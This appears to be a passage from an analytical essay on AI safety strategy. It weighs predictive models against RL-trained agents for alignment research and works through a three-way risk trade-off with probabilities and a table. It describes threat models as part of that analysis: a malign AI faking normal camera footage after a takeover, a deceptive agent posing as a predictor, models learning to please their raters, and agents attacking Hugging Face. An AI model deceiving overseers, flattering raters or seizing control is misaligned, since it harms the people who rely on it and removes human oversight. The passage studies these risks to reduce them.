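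A person's steps may not suit an AI, which is also the difficulty in the sceptic's objection about self-knowledge. Suppose a person would solve a problem in ten short steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would then solve the whole problem 35% of the time. Another method takes three steps that people find tedious, but the model gets each of them right 97% of the time, so it would solve the problem 91% of the time. A model that faithfully predicts what a person would do will use the first method. Reinforcement learning would favour the second, because it earns more reward.

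The AIME experiment is consistent with this. The trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, against 3,248 for the base model, and it wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3. Training seems to have taught it when to keep going and check its work. The text still reads like a person thinking aloud, so the difference between human and machine methods may not be large yet. It will probably grow if companies use rewards to train models on longer tasks with no human examples to follow.

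Prediction also has a smaller disadvantage. A model that learns to predict text has to learn which synonyms and formatting people prefer, although these rarely matter to the task. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect this to be a serious problem, because such details are easier to learn than the substance. A user can also specify the format and tone in the prompt, so the model has less to predict.

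### AI agents as alignment researchers

The sceptic's alternative is to train an AI to do safety research directly. When Hudson wrote, OpenAI had a team called Superalignment. *The Case for Predictive Models* describes the team's plan as aligning an AI of about human ability and having it produce further alignment research. The two approaches overlap at first, because Hubinger and colleagues also wanted early models to suggest research directions, design experiments, criticise arguments and write code.

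An agent can run an experiment, read the results and change its plan. A predictor can write the plan and the code, but people or separate software have to do the rest. An agent can also choose its own methods.

How much this speeds up safety research depends on how much of the research a program can check. Developers can reward a model for code that passes its tests. They would need people's ratings to reward it for choosing a good research direction, and a model can learn to please its raters. The gains that Yue, Zhang and their colleagues measured all come from tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning may have a much smaller real advantage in the parts of alignment research that matter most, even if its results look better to readers.

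The smaller model can be dangerous too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious harm, though they were far less capable than the superintelligence that Hubinger and colleagues worry about predicting. The sceptic could still be right that a larger model would be riskier, but the comparison has to include the dangers of training an agent as well as the dangers of size.

A predictor may also be useful long before it can write years of research. Hudson's alternative is to have it forecast the results of people's own plans. It would only have to forecast better than people do, so developers could try this before GPT-8. He thought this might gain time and improve coordination, though it might not reduce the risk permanently.

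Hubinger and colleagues add that a predictor could warn people against releasing a dangerous AI. If it predicts ruin after the release, people should probably believe it. They shouldn't rely on a prediction that the world will look fine, because the AI might control what the cameras show. The method would therefore miss an AI that could make the world look normal after taking over.

If people keep doing strange things on a predictor's advice, the world becomes stranger, and a later predictor will treat this as slight evidence that a manipulative AI is at work. Users then can't condition on events as improbable as they could before. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects to many odd ones.

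### From a predictor to an agent

Another risk of waiting for GPT-8 is that whoever has it could turn it into an agent. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a developer could do this to a strong predictor without any new research, by training a second model to choose actions whose predicted outcomes a predicted person approves of. This agent might only make the world look good, like a planner that tries to get happy faces on camera.

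The sceptic's case is stronger because even if a laboratory intends to use GPT-8 only for prediction, its competitors, its employees or a thief might use the model dangerously. Hudson thought the largest risk might be that nobody uses predictive models as he hoped, because the laboratory with the strongest one turns it into an agent or uses it to speed up AI development.

Even people who use the model only for prediction can be careless. Training a large model is expensive, so Hubinger and colleagues expect other companies to copy a method that has already worked. Trying a different prompt costs almost nothing, so those companies have much less reason to copy the first company's caution about prompts. A curious employee might ask about their own great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire. Both questions concern a distant future, when a malign AI may have written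 the text the model predicts.

Some users would choose dangerous conditions on purpose. A government could ask for weapon designs from a world in which a global war had prevented advanced AI. A terrorist group could ask about a world in which a pandemic had prevented it, and then try to build the virus. These conditions are close to those that Hubinger and colleagues recommend for safety research, so a filter that blocks every prompt about war or disease would block legitimate uses too. They conclude that laboratories would need strong security, and would have to protect both their models and some information about what the models can do. Others are more likely to build a model with a given capability once they know it is achievable.

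A predictor able to write alignment research could also write research on building more powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect very little time to remain once such a predictor exists, and they want people to work out in detail, well before then, how to use it.

### Three risks that trade against each other

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* divides the ways a plan can fail into three:

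- people act too late, and somebody else builds a dangerous AI first;
- the model predicts a malign AI, and people act on its output;
- the plan causes a disaster in some other way, for example because the supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent.

If the three are independent and have probabilities t, s and d, the plan succeeds with probability

(1 − t) × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

Because the chances of avoiding each of the three risks multiply, it usually helps to reduce a large risk even if a small one rises by the same amount. Suppose t is 60%, s is 1% and d is 30%, which gives a 28% chance of success. If a more ambitious prompt saves time, cutting t to 50% but raising s to 11%, the chance of success rises to 31%. Further one-point trades between t and s raise it to a maximum of 34%, when both are 30.5%.

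The post treats the risk of predicting a malign AI almost as a new resource, because in 2022 nobody was running predictions of this kind and the risk was close to zero. Running several predictions at once on separate parts of a problem increases this risk but reduces the risk of being late. Asking for a paper that trusted researchers have approved also increases it, but reduces the risk of some other disaster. Removing text about AI from the training data makes the model less likely to predict a malign AI but also less capable, so people may run out of time or act on poorer advice.

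The value of saving time depends on how far the solution to alignment is expected to lag behind advanced AI. In one of the post's examples, people expect alignment to be solved in 35 years and advanced AI to arrive in 25, with a standard deviation of five years on each. If the two dates are independent, the chance of solving alignment first is about 8%. The table shows how that chance changes if predictions bring the solution forward. The last column gives the largest added risk of predicting a malign AI that would be worth accepting for each additional five years saved.

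| Years saved | Chance of being in time | Largest added risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 24% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 52% |
| 15 | 76% | 34% |
| 20 | 92% | 17% |
| 25 | 98% | 6% |

The table allows a 67% risk because the plan would almost certainly fail without those five years. The calculation counts being late as no better than acting on a malign AI's advice. Anyone who thinks people might survive being late should accept much less risk than the table allows.

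The disagreement between the sceptic and Hudson can be stated more precisely in terms of the same three risks. Making full use of GPT-6 lowers the risk of being late but raises the risk of some other disaster, because reinforcement learning may produce an agent with goals of its own. Waiting for GPT-8 raises the risk of being late. If people then ask GPT-8 for research from an improbable world, they also raise the risk of predicting a malign AI, and GPT-8 would imitate such an AI more skilfully than GPT-6 could. Waiting makes sense only if pure prediction lowers the risk of other disasters by enough to outweigh both increases.

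The three risks are probably not independent. If AI progresses quickly, people have less time, a predictor gives a higher probability to malign AIs, and each new model is harder to check. Trading one risk for another helps less when all three rise together.

### What an agreement to wait would require

The agreement in the sceptic's example is unusual because companies would have to keep training larger models while refusing to use them in the most profitable way. Each would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a company was training an agent or only running a predictor.

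A company that pauses training after an accident gains time to fix its safeguards, but it hasn't agreed to use its models only for prediction. If companies stopped building larger models altogether, GPT-8 would never arrive, and people would have to get more out of the models they already had. A long pause would therefore suit the sceptic's approach at least as well as Hudson's. Willingness to pause would show that companies can sometimes hold back, but it would be weak evidence that they could keep to the more unusual agreement to use models only for prediction.

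Hubinger and colleagues also favour prediction because they think it is better understood. They imagine engineers planning the longest bridge ever built. A computer program's estimates favour steel over concrete, but they are known to be less accurate for steel. The engineers might sensibly choose concrete, because the estimate for steel could miss problems that nobody has thought of. Hubinger and colleagues compare prediction to concrete, since they see it as much simpler than the mixture of rewards that shapes an agent.

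The argument works when the choice is between a predictor and an agent of the same size. But in the sceptic's example, the predictor is also much larger than anything people have tested, so it brings unknown problems. People would have years of experience with models like GPT-6 and none with GPT-8, and a simple training goal would only partly make up for that lack of experience.
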